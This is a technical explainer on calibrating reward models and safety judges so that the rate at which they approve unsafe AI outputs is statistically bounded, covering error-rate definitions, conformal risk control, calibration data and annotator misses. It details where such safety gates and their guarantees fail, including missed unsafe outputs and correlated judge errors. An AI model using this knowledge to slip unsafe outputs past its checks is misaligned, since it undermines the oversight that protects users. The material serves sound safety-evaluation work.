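# Guaranteed bounds on how often a reward model approves unsafe behavior

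## How a reward model approves something, and which error rate to bound

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's output, given the prompt or situation that led to it. The score is a single number, and a higher number stands for a better output. Developers train reward models on a limited number of human judgments, then use them to score the far larger number of outputs that nobody has time to read. Often, an output is approved if its score is above a threshold. Approval can mean that a training program rewards the output, that a chatbot sends it to the user, or, if the output is an action such as a tap on a phone screen, that the software carries it out.

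Reward models make mistakes, so some unsafe outputs will usually score above any threshold low enough to let useful ones through. Statistical methods can limit how often this happens, with finite-sample guarantees, which hold exactly for the number of labelled examples used, not only as that number grows without limit. Before using one, a developer has to know what the score measures and choose which of several error rates to limit.

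### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

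Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). That loss is large when the losing response has the higher score and close to zero when the winner leads by a wide margin.

Raters may be torn when they have to weigh helpfulness against harm in one judgment, so in *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked them to rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and trained a model on each set of rankings. The harmlessness model is a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. (Reversing its sign turns it into a reward model for safety, so "above the threshold" can apply to both models.) The raters also labelled each response safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories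 of harm. The cost model's training loss has an extra term for these labels, which pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and that of safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as another Bradley-Terry comparison, against an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward can be the raw score or an all-or-nothing version of it. In one training condition in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), the reward was one when a safety judge put the probability of harm below 0.5 and zero otherwise, so every rewarded response was an approved one. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) lists response filtering and ranking among the other common uses of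 the scores. The simplest form of ranking is best-of-N, in which a system samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-N has no threshold of its own, so if all N responses are unsafe, it returns an unsafe one unless the developer sets a minimum score and no response reaches it.

For software agents, the same decision applies to actions. *CORA* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent with a model that estimates the risk of each proposed tap or entry. The agent acts on its own only when the estimated risk is at or below a threshold.

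### Why a raw threshold has no built-in meaning

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt therefore changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state in *Helping or Herding?* that pairwise data determine the score r(x, y) only up to a constant C(x), which may be different for each prompt.

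Suppose a safe response to one prompt scores 1 and an unsafe response scores −1, while for a second prompt the safe response scores 6 and the unsafe one 4. The gap is two points for each prompt, so the pairwise loss is the same. A threshold of zero approves the unsafe response to the second prompt. A threshold of 4.5 rejects both unsafe responses, but it also rejects the safe response to the first prompt. Training alone does not favor one set of per-prompt offsets over another.

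A developer can fix the constant C(x), but not every way of doing so helps with safety. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models, which makes no sense if each has its own offsets, so they added a small penalty that pulls the two scores of each training pair toward a sum of zero. This fixes C(x), but it centers a pair of unsafe responses on zero just as it does a pair of safe ones. The other way is to ask raters a question that has an absolute answer. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let raters reject all the responses on offer. A score in their model is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the response over rejecting everything, so a positive score means that the response is more likely than not to be picked over rejection. The threshold is whatever raters find good enough for a given prompt, so it varies between prompts, which suits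 judgments of quality better than it suits a fixed standard of harm.

The safety labels in a cost model serve a similar purpose, but Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons can outweigh them. In their toy example, two responses are both labelled safe, but raters always judge the second to be slightly more harmful. The comparisons raise the second response's cost, while its label lowers it. K responses allow K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but have only K labels. By the paper's calculation, five responses are enough to give the second response a cost of about 0.1, and any cost above zero counts as unsafe.

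The example overstates the problem, because it counts each label once per response, whereas the loss of Dai and colleagues counts the labels again in every comparison. With that weighting, and the first response held at a cost of −0.9 as in the example, the second response's cost settles at −0.45, which still counts as safe. The measurements of Pandit and colleagues are stronger evidence of a problem. They took 1,000 responses from a model trained with Safe RLHF and scored them with both the Safe RLHF cost model and their own, which they had trained only on safe and unsafe labels. The Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 responses safe. Their own rated 786 safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. So at least 714 of the 1,000 responses were safe, but a threshold of zero on the Safe RLHF cost model approved at most 86 safe responses. Pandit and colleagues attribute this to a sensitivity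 to alarming words such as "lock picking", which no constant can correct.

A developer can still set a valid threshold by ignoring the nominal meaning of the score, looking at how labelled unsafe outputs score, and putting the threshold high enough to stop most of them. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) makes the point, for a gate that routes inputs between two models, that the guarantee holds for any score and that the quality of the score affects only how much gets through. A global threshold on a reward model with stray offsets is therefore valid but wasteful, like the threshold of 4.5 in the example above.

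Recalibration doesn't fix this waste either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a layer that converts reward scores into probabilities before using them for safety decisions. The layer makes the scores easier to interpret, but if its only input is the score and it maps higher scores to higher probabilities, it keeps all outputs in the same order. The unsafe response with a score of 4 still ranks above the safe one with a score of 1. The experiments in the routing paper are consistent with this. Recalibration cut the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.18 to 0.06, but changed the share of inputs that passed the gate by at most 2.5 percentage points. That share depended on how well the score ranked good inputs above bad ones.

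Standard tests of reward models do not detect the problem, since they too compare responses to a single prompt. The safety part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 450 prompts, each with one response that declines a request and three that comply when they should not. The leading models gave the top score to the right response on about 88% to 97% of the prompts, and to an unsafe response on the rest. Adding a constant to all four scores for a prompt would not change these results, so a reward model could rank perfectly on the benchmark and still approve many unsafe responses when a single threshold is used for all prompts.

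### Three error rates

Safe RLHF trains the language model so that the mean cost of its responses stays at or below zero. The mean is a poor measure of how often responses are harmful, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model that met this limit with a mean cost of −0.58, but the costs had a spread of 16.70. If the spread is a standard deviation and the costs roughly follow a bell curve, close to half of the responses had a cost above zero.

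A limit on frequency has to specify "out of what", and there are three useful answers.

- The **false-approval rate** is the probability that the system approves an output, given that the output is unsafe.
- The **joint unsafe-approval rate** is the probability that an output is both unsafe and approved, out of all outputs.
- The **unsafe share of approvals** is the probability that an output is unsafe, given that the system approved it. Work on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, calls this selective risk.

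Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, and a threshold approves 5% of the unsafe outputs and 90% of the safe ones. It approves 10 unsafe outputs and 8,820 safe ones. Now suppose the number of unsafe outputs rises to 4,000 while both approval rates stay the same.

| | 200 unsafe of 10,000 | 4,000 unsafe of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs approved | 10 | 200 |
| Safe outputs approved | 8,820 | 5,400 |
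| False-approval rate | 5% | 5% |
| Joint unsafe-approval rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Unsafe share of approvals | about 0.11% | about 3.6% |

The reward model and the threshold are the same in both columns, but the joint rate is 20 times higher in the second column and the unsafe share is more than 30 times higher. Both quantities depend on the fraction of outputs that are unsafe. If π is that fraction, F is the false-approval rate and T is the fraction of safe outputs approved, the joint rate is πF and the unsafe share is πF / (πF + (1 − π)T).

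The joint rate is the natural measure of total harm, and *CORA* limits it, using 1% as an example. This limit has two problems. First, if π is low enough, a developer can meet the limit while approving everything. That policy would meet a 2% limit in the left-hand column but give a joint rate of 40% in the right-hand one. Second, *CORA* says its limit means that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the formula divides by all the actions the agent proposes. If the agent carries out only a tenth of them, up to 10% of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

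The unsafe share is how often a user who sees only approved outputs sees an unsafe one, but it can be similar for models with very different false-approval rates. In the comparison by Pandit and colleagues, it was 8.5% for the Safe RLHF cost model (8 of 94) and 9.2% for their own model (72 of 786). Both models scored the same 1,000 responses, so the second model's false-approval rate was nine times the first's. The second model approved 714 safe responses, so at most 286 of the 1,000 were unsafe, and its false-approval rate was at least 25% (72 of 286).

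For setting a threshold, the false-approval rate is the best of the three to bound because it does not change when unsafe outputs merely become more common, as could happen when a language model is trained to pursue reward. A bound on it also bounds the joint rate, which is never larger, and multiplying that bound by an upper estimate of π gives a tighter figure. However, F can change if the kind of unsafe output changes. The 5% in the right-hand column assumes that the 3,800 additional unsafe outputs are of the same kind as the first 200.

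A measurement from November 2026 suggests how large F can be in practice. Lee and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. When Jev was at least 93% confident, its verdict was final, and less certain cases went to a stronger judge. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that humans had labelled harmful, or 11.2%, not counting any that the stronger judge might also pass. Two open safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, passed 10.9% and 12.4% when they sent on the same fraction of cases. Lee and colleagues had picked the 93% cutoff because at least 95% of Jev's confident verdicts were correct on 100 test items. That accuracy covers safe and unsafe responses together, so it can be high even when the judge passes one in nine harmful responses. Raising the cutoff to 99% lowered Jev's rate from 11.2% to 1.9%, but 63% of all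 responses then went to the stronger judge.

### What a guarantee promises

The observed rate is 30 in 267, and with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 16%. To get from an observed rate to a guaranteed one, a developer needs a calibration set (labelled examples not used to train the reward model) and an assumption about how those examples relate to future outputs.

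The usual assumption is exchangeability. Examples are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but independence is not necessary, as *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains. For example, if you pick one of two differently bent coins at random and toss it ten times, the tosses are not independent, because early heads suggest that the coin favors heads, but every ordering of the same results is equally likely. Exchangeability fails if the calibration outputs come from last month's language model and future outputs come from a retrained version. It can also fail for successive actions within one task, which is why *CORA* recommends keeping whole tasks together when splitting the data.

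Under exchangeability, a new unsafe output is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the unsafe calibration examples. Suppose a developer has 99 of these examples and approves only outputs that score above the fifth-highest. A new unsafe output passes only if it ranks among the top five of 100, which has a probability of 5%, or less if there are ties. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to screen actions, and notes that the score must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration examples and that the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets.

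This kind of averaged guarantee is called a marginal guarantee, and an individual developer's false-approval rate can still exceed the bound. If 100 developers each drew their own 99 independent examples and followed the rule, their false-approval rates would average 5%, but about 44 of them would have a rate above 5% without knowing it. A high-probability guarantee applies to the threshold that a developer actually chose, and fails for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. With the same 99 examples, a developer who approves only outputs that score above the second-highest example has a false-approval rate of at most 5% for about 96% of calibration sets. This higher threshold also rejects more safe outputs.

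The high-probability form is the better choice for a system that will approve millions of outputs with one threshold, because that threshold depends on a single draw of calibration data. In both forms, the n in a bound on the false-approval rate is the number of unsafe calibration examples. If 2% of outputs are unsafe, as in the left-hand column of the table, labelling 10,000 random outputs gives an n of about 200.

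## Collecting and labelling the unsafe examples

A bound on the false-approval rate applies to unsafe outputs of the same kind as those in the calibration set. The meaning of the guarantee therefore depends on which prompts the developer uses, which model answers them, what counts as unsafe and who labels the outputs.

### Which outputs to label

The simplest valid plan is to take a random sample of the prompts that the system will receive and collect outputs from the model that the developer will deploy. A collection of dangerous prompts can't replace this sample, because a model can respond safely to a dangerous prompt. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and used another language model to judge which responses complied with a malicious request. About 53%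 of the prompts were labelled malicious in their source datasets, but only 3.66% of the 41,944 responses were harmful. If a developer had copied the prompt labels onto the responses, at least 93% of the responses labelled unsafe would have been safe.

The models also failed at different rates and on different prompts. The share of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 drew one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. A threshold that blocks one model's unsafe outputs may therefore let another's through, even if both models answer the same prompts.

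The definition of "unsafe" also limits what the guarantee covers. The judge in this experiment labelled responses by whether they complied with a malicious intent, so a bound based on its labels would not cover dangerous medical advice in answer to an innocent question.

The calibration set must exclude any examples used to train the reward model. Training usually lowers the scores of the unsafe examples it uses more than it lowers the scores of new ones. A threshold calibrated on those examples is therefore too low, and new unsafe outputs pass more often than the bound allows. Tuning on the calibration set causes the same problem. A developer who uses it to pick the best of ten reward models will tend to pick one that did well on those examples partly by chance, so such choices need a separate validation set.

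### The price of rare examples

Guaranteeing a false-approval rate of at most 1%, with a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, requires at least 299 unsafe examples. With fewer, a threshold that approves 1% of unsafe outputs would have more than a 5% chance of rejecting every example. If 3.66% of outputs are unsafe, the rate Mishra and colleagues measured, finding 300 unsafe examples requires labelling about 8,200 random outputs. If only 0.1% are unsafe, it requires labelling about 300,000, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each.

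One shortcut is to run an automated filter on every output and have people label only the ones it flags. Unsafe outputs that the filter misses then never reach the calibration set, and the reward model may well miss them too.

Another shortcut is to produce unsafe examples by attacking the model (red-teaming) or writing them synthetically. *ATBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark of AI agents' actions, has 497 unsafe cases out of 1,000. A bound computed from attacks or synthetic cases is not guaranteed to hold in ordinary use. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested safety filters on several such sources. One filter, WildGuard, caught all 50 responses in a set of successful attacks. If those 50 were a random sample of attacks of that type, a developer could say with 95% confidence that WildGuard misses at most 5.8% of them. On 270 real conversations from the ToxicChat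 dataset, its accuracy was only 66%. This is not a false-approval rate, because it mixes misses with false alarms and ToxicChat has its own labelling standard, but it gives reason not to assume that the 5.8% bound would hold for ordinary users.

Red-team examples are still useful next to natural ones. A developer can set one threshold from each source and use the higher of the two. Each bound then holds for its own source, and the false-approval rate for any mixture is an average of the two rates. (If each bound may fail with probability δ, the chance that at least one fails is at most 2δ.)

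### Twenty responses to one prompt

When unsafe outputs are scarce, sampling many responses to the few prompts that produce them can make the bound on false approvals too low. Suppose a developer collects 100 unsafe examples by taking 20 responses to each of five prompts and, as an extreme case, all 20 responses to a prompt get the same score. If each example came from a different prompt, approving only outputs that score above the fifth-highest example would limit the false-approval rate to 5 in 101. But here the five highest examples all belong to one prompt, so the threshold is the highest of only five scores. An unsafe response to a new prompt scores above it one time in six, or about 17% of the time.

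Real responses to the same prompt are only partly alike. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + ρ(m − 1) for groups of m items with a correlation of ρ inside each group. With 20 responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 20 responses carry about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that perfectly correlated items count as a single observation, while uncorrelated items count in full. The formula applies to the error of an average, so it gives a rough idea of how much data there is but no finite-sample guarantee.

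To restore the guarantee, the developer first has to split the data by prompt, so that all responses to the same prompt go to the same set, either training or calibration. The developer then has to count prompts rather than responses, and the cleanest way is to draw one response per prompt before labelling. If the prompts are independent, the unsafe responses drawn are independent too, and n is the number of those unsafe responses. When prompts are plentiful, this doesn't raise the cost of labelling, because 20 labels cost the same whether they go to one prompt or to 20.

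*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) offers a weighted count for when groups are scarce. The method assumes that groups are exchangeable and that items are exchangeable within each group, as with pupils from randomly chosen classrooms. If a prompt has N unsafe responses, each gets a weight of 1/N. For K prompts, the developer picks a threshold so that the total weight of the examples scoring above it, plus 1, is at most α(K + 1). With 99 prompts and α = 5%, the examples above the threshold can have a total weight of up to 4. If each prompt has just one response, this is the usual rule of approving only what scores above the fifth-highest of 99. The guarantee is marginal and covers one unsafe response to a new prompt.

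The weighted count treats all prompts in the set equally, but a prompt that always draws an unsafe response produces 20 times as many unsafe outputs as an equally common prompt that does so once in 20 attempts. If the reward model often approves unsafe responses to the first prompt, the weighted bound can hold while the false-approval rate over all unsafe outputs exceeds it. Sampling one response per prompt before labelling avoids this.

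For a software agent, the unit is the whole run (the trajectory), or the task if the agent attempts it several times.

### Calibrating against the worst approved response

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats each prompt as one calibration example. Its machine score measures harm, so the system approves responses that score *below* a cutoff λ. For each calibration prompt, a language model generates a set of candidate responses and people rate each one for harm. The loss for that prompt is the worst human rating among the approved candidates, or zero if the system approves none and declines to answer. Raising λ can only add approved candidates, so it never lowers the loss. The method computes an upper confidence limit on the overall risk at each λ, then picks the highest λ for which the limit stays within the target at that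 λ and at every lower one. Because the loss is the worst rating, the guarantee covers any choice among the approved candidates, including the most helpful one.

The overall risk can be the average loss over the worst 10% of prompts, known in finance as conditional value at risk. This measure reflects both how severe the bad cases are and how common they are. If the ratings are 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, and the risk is a plain average over all prompts, the method bounds the share of prompts with at least one unsafe approved candidate. A system that returns one of the candidates can't have a joint unsafe-approval rate higher than that share.

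Chen and colleagues used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 40 Llama 2 7B responses to each, which they cut down to at most 32 candidates per prompt. They calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, with risk targets from 0.15 to 0.35 and an allowed 5% chance of failure. They tried three versions of the confidence limit, and all three kept the risk within the target. They also varied how well the machine score agreed with the "human" one, from a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.78. With better agreement, it took fewer samples to get a response that passed.

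The "human" ratings of these responses came from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, not from people. Having people rate every candidate could have required 320,000 labels. The machine scores came from copies of Detoxify retrained on skewed data. The experiment therefore tests the statistics well but provides little evidence about how people and reward models disagree.

Chen and colleagues describe their guarantees as finite-sample, but the guarantee for their main version holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit. The other two versions do have finite-sample guarantees, but they are more conservative. With 6,000 calibration prompts, one of them assigns the highest possible loss to about the worst 1.8% of prompts. If losses run from 0 to 1, this alone adds about 0.18 to the estimated average loss for the worst 10%, which is more than the lowest target. All three versions assume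 that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. They also count a refusal as harmless, so their guarantees don't cover a system that keeps sampling until a response passes.

### Unsafe outputs that annotators miss

When a classifier replaces human raters, its mistakes become part of the definition of harm. Guarantees about a learned cost model have the same weakness. Human annotators also make mistakes. Missing an unsafe output damages the guarantee far more than flagging a safe one.

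Take 1,000 unsafe outputs, of which annotators miss 10%. They find 900, and the reward model approves 1% of those, or 9. Of the 100 they miss, it approves half, or 50. The true false-approval rate is 59 in 1,000, or 5.9%, but the developer sees 9 in 900, or 1%. In general, if annotators miss a fraction m of unsafe outputs,

true rate = (1 − m) × (rate among those found) + m × (rate among those missed).

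Collecting more labels of the same quality does not correct for the unsafe outputs that annotators miss. Suppose they miss 10% of unsafe outputs, and the reward model approves 1% of the ones they find. If it also approved every output they missed, its true approval rate for unsafe outputs would be 10.9%. A stricter threshold that blocked every unsafe output they found could still leave that rate at 10%.

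If annotators missed unsafe outputs at random, the two rates in the formula would be equal and the only loss would be a smaller n. Random misses are unlikely, because an output that misleads an annotator can also mislead a reward model, especially if the annotator is a language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or share a developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a test of automated grading, language models also repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the commercial judge described earlier.

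The opposite mistake, labelling a safe output unsafe, usually makes the threshold too strict, because safe outputs tend to score higher and including them among the unsafe examples raises the threshold. Suppose one in ten of the "unsafe" examples is really safe, and the developer wants at most 5% of the "unsafe" examples to pass. Then at most half of the mislabelled safe examples can pass, even if every truly unsafe example is rejected. If the mislabelled examples are typical of safe outputs, the system rejects at least half of its safe outputs.

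Safe outputs mislabelled as unsafe make the measured approval rate too low only if the reward model scores them even lower than the truly unsafe ones, perhaps because they contain alarming words. Even then, the effect is small. If one in ten examples is mislabelled this way and the limit is 5%, the true rate can reach 5.6% (5% divided by 0.9). If one in ten unsafe outputs is missed instead, the true rate can reach 14.5%.

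Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, prove a general version. Applied to a reward model, their result bounds the false-approval rate by α plus a correction. The correction is the approval rate of truly unsafe outputs minus the approval rate of outputs labelled unsafe, averaged over calibration sets. It is zero or negative if safe outputs pass any threshold at least as often as unsafe ones, and if labelling errors do not depend on content among outputs of the same true class. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) concludes more broadly that users can generally feel safe with noisy labels, except in a few adversarial cases. That is too optimistic for safety labels. Subtle harm is easier to miss than obvious harm, so labelling errors depend on content and the second condition fails.

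Most corrections for label noise assume that labelling errors do not depend on the input once the true label is given. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) makes this assumption and recovers the right threshold from noisy labels when the noise level is known. A version of the Neyman-Pearson algorithm, a method for setting thresholds, also adjusts for label noise.

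A more direct remedy is to have experts relabel a small sample and measure the errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α. If a judge catches a fraction TPR of the failures and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the successes, it flags a fraction FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α of all cases when the failure rate is α. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few expert labels with many from a judge.

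The experts should relabel a sample of the outputs that the reward model approves, including those that the first annotators called safe, because the annotators' catch rate on approved outputs can differ from their overall rate. In the example above, annotators catch 90% of unsafe outputs overall, but only 9 of the 59 that the reward model approves, or 15%. Suppose they also flag 2% of safe outputs and 2.88% of all approved outputs. The formula then puts the unsafe share of approved outputs at 1% with a catch rate of 90%, and at about 6.6% with the correct rate of 15%.

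### How much people disagree

People overturn published safety labels often enough that miss rates of 10% or more are plausible. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset and disagreed with the original label on 27.5% of them. They changed 12.3% of the prompts from harmful to safe and 15.2% from safe to harmful. The second kind of change is the dangerous one, because it suggests that the original labelling missed a harmful prompt. It was more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%), which disguise their purpose, than among the others (7.0%). Suleymanov and colleagues changed a label only when all three human auditors agreed, and still changed about one in seven labels in BeaverTails and ToxicChat.

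Some of the disputed labels are hard to defend. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) found a benchmark that labelled the prompt "How much is a fatal dose?" safe and a request for the driver's license number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character, unsafe. They were explaining their own filter's errors, so they had a reason to look for bad labels. Other labels made sense only in a conversation the filter never saw, so annotators and the reward model should see the same context.

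High overall agreement can hide disagreement about the unsafe cases. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two automated judges agreed on 90% of 400 responses, but one judge labelled 62 responses unsafe and the other labelled 26 of those safe. A low error rate among "safe" labels can also hide many missed unsafe cases. The three annotators in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) each checked 76 responses that a judge had labelled safe and overturned 1, 0 and 3 of those labels, or 1.75% on average. At that rate, a judge that labels 200 of 10,000 outputs unsafe would miss about 170 unsafe outputs among the other 9,800.

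Agreement was higher for *ATBench*, where five reviewers checked all 1,000 cases and changed only five of the safe or unsafe verdicts. However, the reviewers belonged to the team that built the benchmark, and the cases had already passed automated filtering, which may have removed the ambiguous ones.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines why annotators disagree, using 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated. Some raters misread the task and marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful, which clearer instructions can fix. Others disagreed about cases the policy left open, such as a chatbot that changes the subject when it could refuse. The developer has to settle these cases before labelling begins. Differences in values are harder to resolve, and a majority vote hides them. It labelled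 some responses safe even though most members of particular demographic groups considered them unsafe.

The calibration set also depends on how the annotators' labels are combined. Two people labelled 1,050 of the responses that Mishra and colleagues collected, and they agreed on 92.6% of them. One flagged 161 as harmful and the other 103, so both flagged 93 and at least one flagged 171. Counting a response as unsafe when either annotator flags it is better for calibration, because including a safe response by mistake usually loses only some useful outputs, while leaving out an unsafe one can make the guarantee false.

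## Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

Once people have labelled the unsafe examples, the developer scores them with the reward model and decides how many the threshold may let through. For a 1% limit, letting through 1% of them is slightly too lenient, because the developer picks the threshold to suit those particular examples. With 100 unsafe examples, that threshold approves only the highest-scoring one. A new unsafe output then passes if it ranks first or second among all 101, which happens almost 2% of the time. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule that corrects for this at any number of examples.

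### The rule and its proof

The rule needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the decision about an example is at a given threshold. The loss must have a known maximum B and never increase as the threshold becomes stricter. The simplest loss for a reward model is 1 if the system approves an unsafe output and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. Raising the threshold can only lower this loss or leave it unchanged.

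Let Lᵢ(t) be the loss of example i at threshold t, and let α be the average loss that the developer will accept. The developer picks the lowest threshold at which

(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no threshold satisfies this, the developer uses the strictest one, which rejects everything. If the calibration examples and the next example are exchangeable, the expected loss of the next example at the chosen threshold, t̂, is at most α. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that the expectation averages over calibration sets as well as new examples.

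The proof compares t̂ with t\*, the threshold that the developer would choose if the next example were already known. t\* is the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples is at most α.

1. The rule for t̂ counts the next example's loss as B, the most it can be. Any threshold that satisfies the rule therefore also keeps the true average of the n + 1 losses within α, so t̂ is never lower than t\*.
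2. Losses never increase as the threshold rises, so the next example's loss at t̂ is at most its loss at t\*.
3. Finding t\* requires the n + 1 examples but not the knowledge of which one is new. Under exchangeability, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at t\* is their average loss, which is at most α.

*CORA*, the paper on phone-operating agents, omits the step through t\* from its proof and equates the next example's expected loss at t̂ with the expected average loss over all n + 1 examples. These are not equal, because the developer chose t̂ to suit the calibration examples, which therefore tend to have lower losses than the new one. The conclusion in *CORA* still holds, since the proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues covers it.

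With enough calibration examples, the rule also keeps the expected loss close to the limit α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for independent examples whose losses do not all jump at the same threshold, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). They tested the method on a model that marks polyp pixels in medical images, using the fraction of polyp pixels missed as the loss. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

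As the polyp example shows, the loss can be a fraction. If raters grade harm from 0 to 1, the loss for an approved output can be its grade, and the guarantee then limits the average harm let through. One approved output with a grade of 1 counts the same as ten with a grade of 0.1, so a developer who cares most about rare disasters would need to adjust the grades first. The method does not directly apply to the share of approved outputs that are unsafe, because that share can rise when the threshold becomes stricter.

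### Calibrating on unsafe examples only

To bound the false-approval rate, the developer applies the rule to the unsafe examples alone. The sum of the losses is then m, the number of unsafe examples that the threshold approves, and a threshold is acceptable if

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with this yes-or-no loss, their method reduces to split conformal prediction, an older technique that sets a cutoff by ranking the scores of held-out examples. Here it ranks only the scores of unsafe outputs.

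With 999 unsafe examples and a limit of 1%, the rule requires (m + 1)/1,000 to be at most 1%, so the threshold may approve nine of the examples. The developer therefore sets it equal to the tenth-highest score. A new unsafe output then passes if it ranks among the top ten of 1,000, which has a probability of exactly 1% if there are no ties. The calibration examples pass at a slightly lower rate of 9 in 999, or about 0.9%. The proof in *CORA* does not account for this difference.

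The rule also requires a minimum number of unsafe examples. Even if a threshold rejects every unsafe example, the left-hand side is (0 + 1)/(n + 1), so n must be at least 1/α − 1. The minimum is 99 for a limit of 1%, 999 for 0.1% and 9,999 for 0.01%. With fewer examples, the rule rejects all outputs, however good the reward model is.

Above the minimum number of examples, the number of unsafe examples the reward model may approve rises in steps. With a 1% limit, it may approve none of 198 unsafe examples but one of 199. With 198, the threshold has to be the highest unsafe score, so a single unsafe example with an unusually high score can force the system to reject most safe outputs. With 999, the developer can ignore the nine highest unsafe scores, which makes the threshold more stable.

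The minimum of 99 examples is lower than the 299 required for a high-probability guarantee with the same limit and a δ of 5%, because a marginal guarantee is weaker.

### Warnings for drivers and robots

Robotics researchers used this approach to limit missed hazards before it was applied to language models. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) calibrated warning systems that predict whether a situation is about to become dangerous. A missing warning corresponds to an approved output, so their false negative rate, the fraction of dangerous situations that raise no warning, corresponds to the false-approval rate. They computed the warning threshold from dangerous situations only.

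In the driving experiment, Luo and colleagues used a model that predicts the movements of nearby cars. They counted a situation as dangerous if another car would come too close. Moments from the same drive resemble each other, so they took only one trajectory from each recorded scene. A developer should take one response per prompt for the same reason. The calibration sets contained only about 50 to 70 dangerous situations. Over 100 random splits, the average miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit, and on one of the two driving datasets well under 1% of safe situations raised an alarm.

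A robot that picks up objects was harder to monitor. The score was a neural network's estimate of the chance that a grasp would succeed. With a limit of 5%, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms for 11% of the successful ones. With a limit of 10%, it missed 10% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms for 4% of the successful ones.

Luo and colleagues then replaced the grasp score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but 90% to 95% of the successful grasps triggered an alarm. A random score passes safe and unsafe cases at the same rate, so a system allowed to pass only 5% of failures also passes only about 5% of successes. Meeting the bound is therefore no evidence that a reward model can tell safe outputs from unsafe ones, and a developer who reports the bound should also report the fraction of safe outputs that the system approves.

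Luo and colleagues also found that their results hardly changed when they deleted safe examples from the calibration data, which made dangerous situations look more common than they were. The threshold depends only on the dangerous examples, so a developer can collect more of them without keeping the natural proportion of safe ones, as long as the dangerous examples remain typical.

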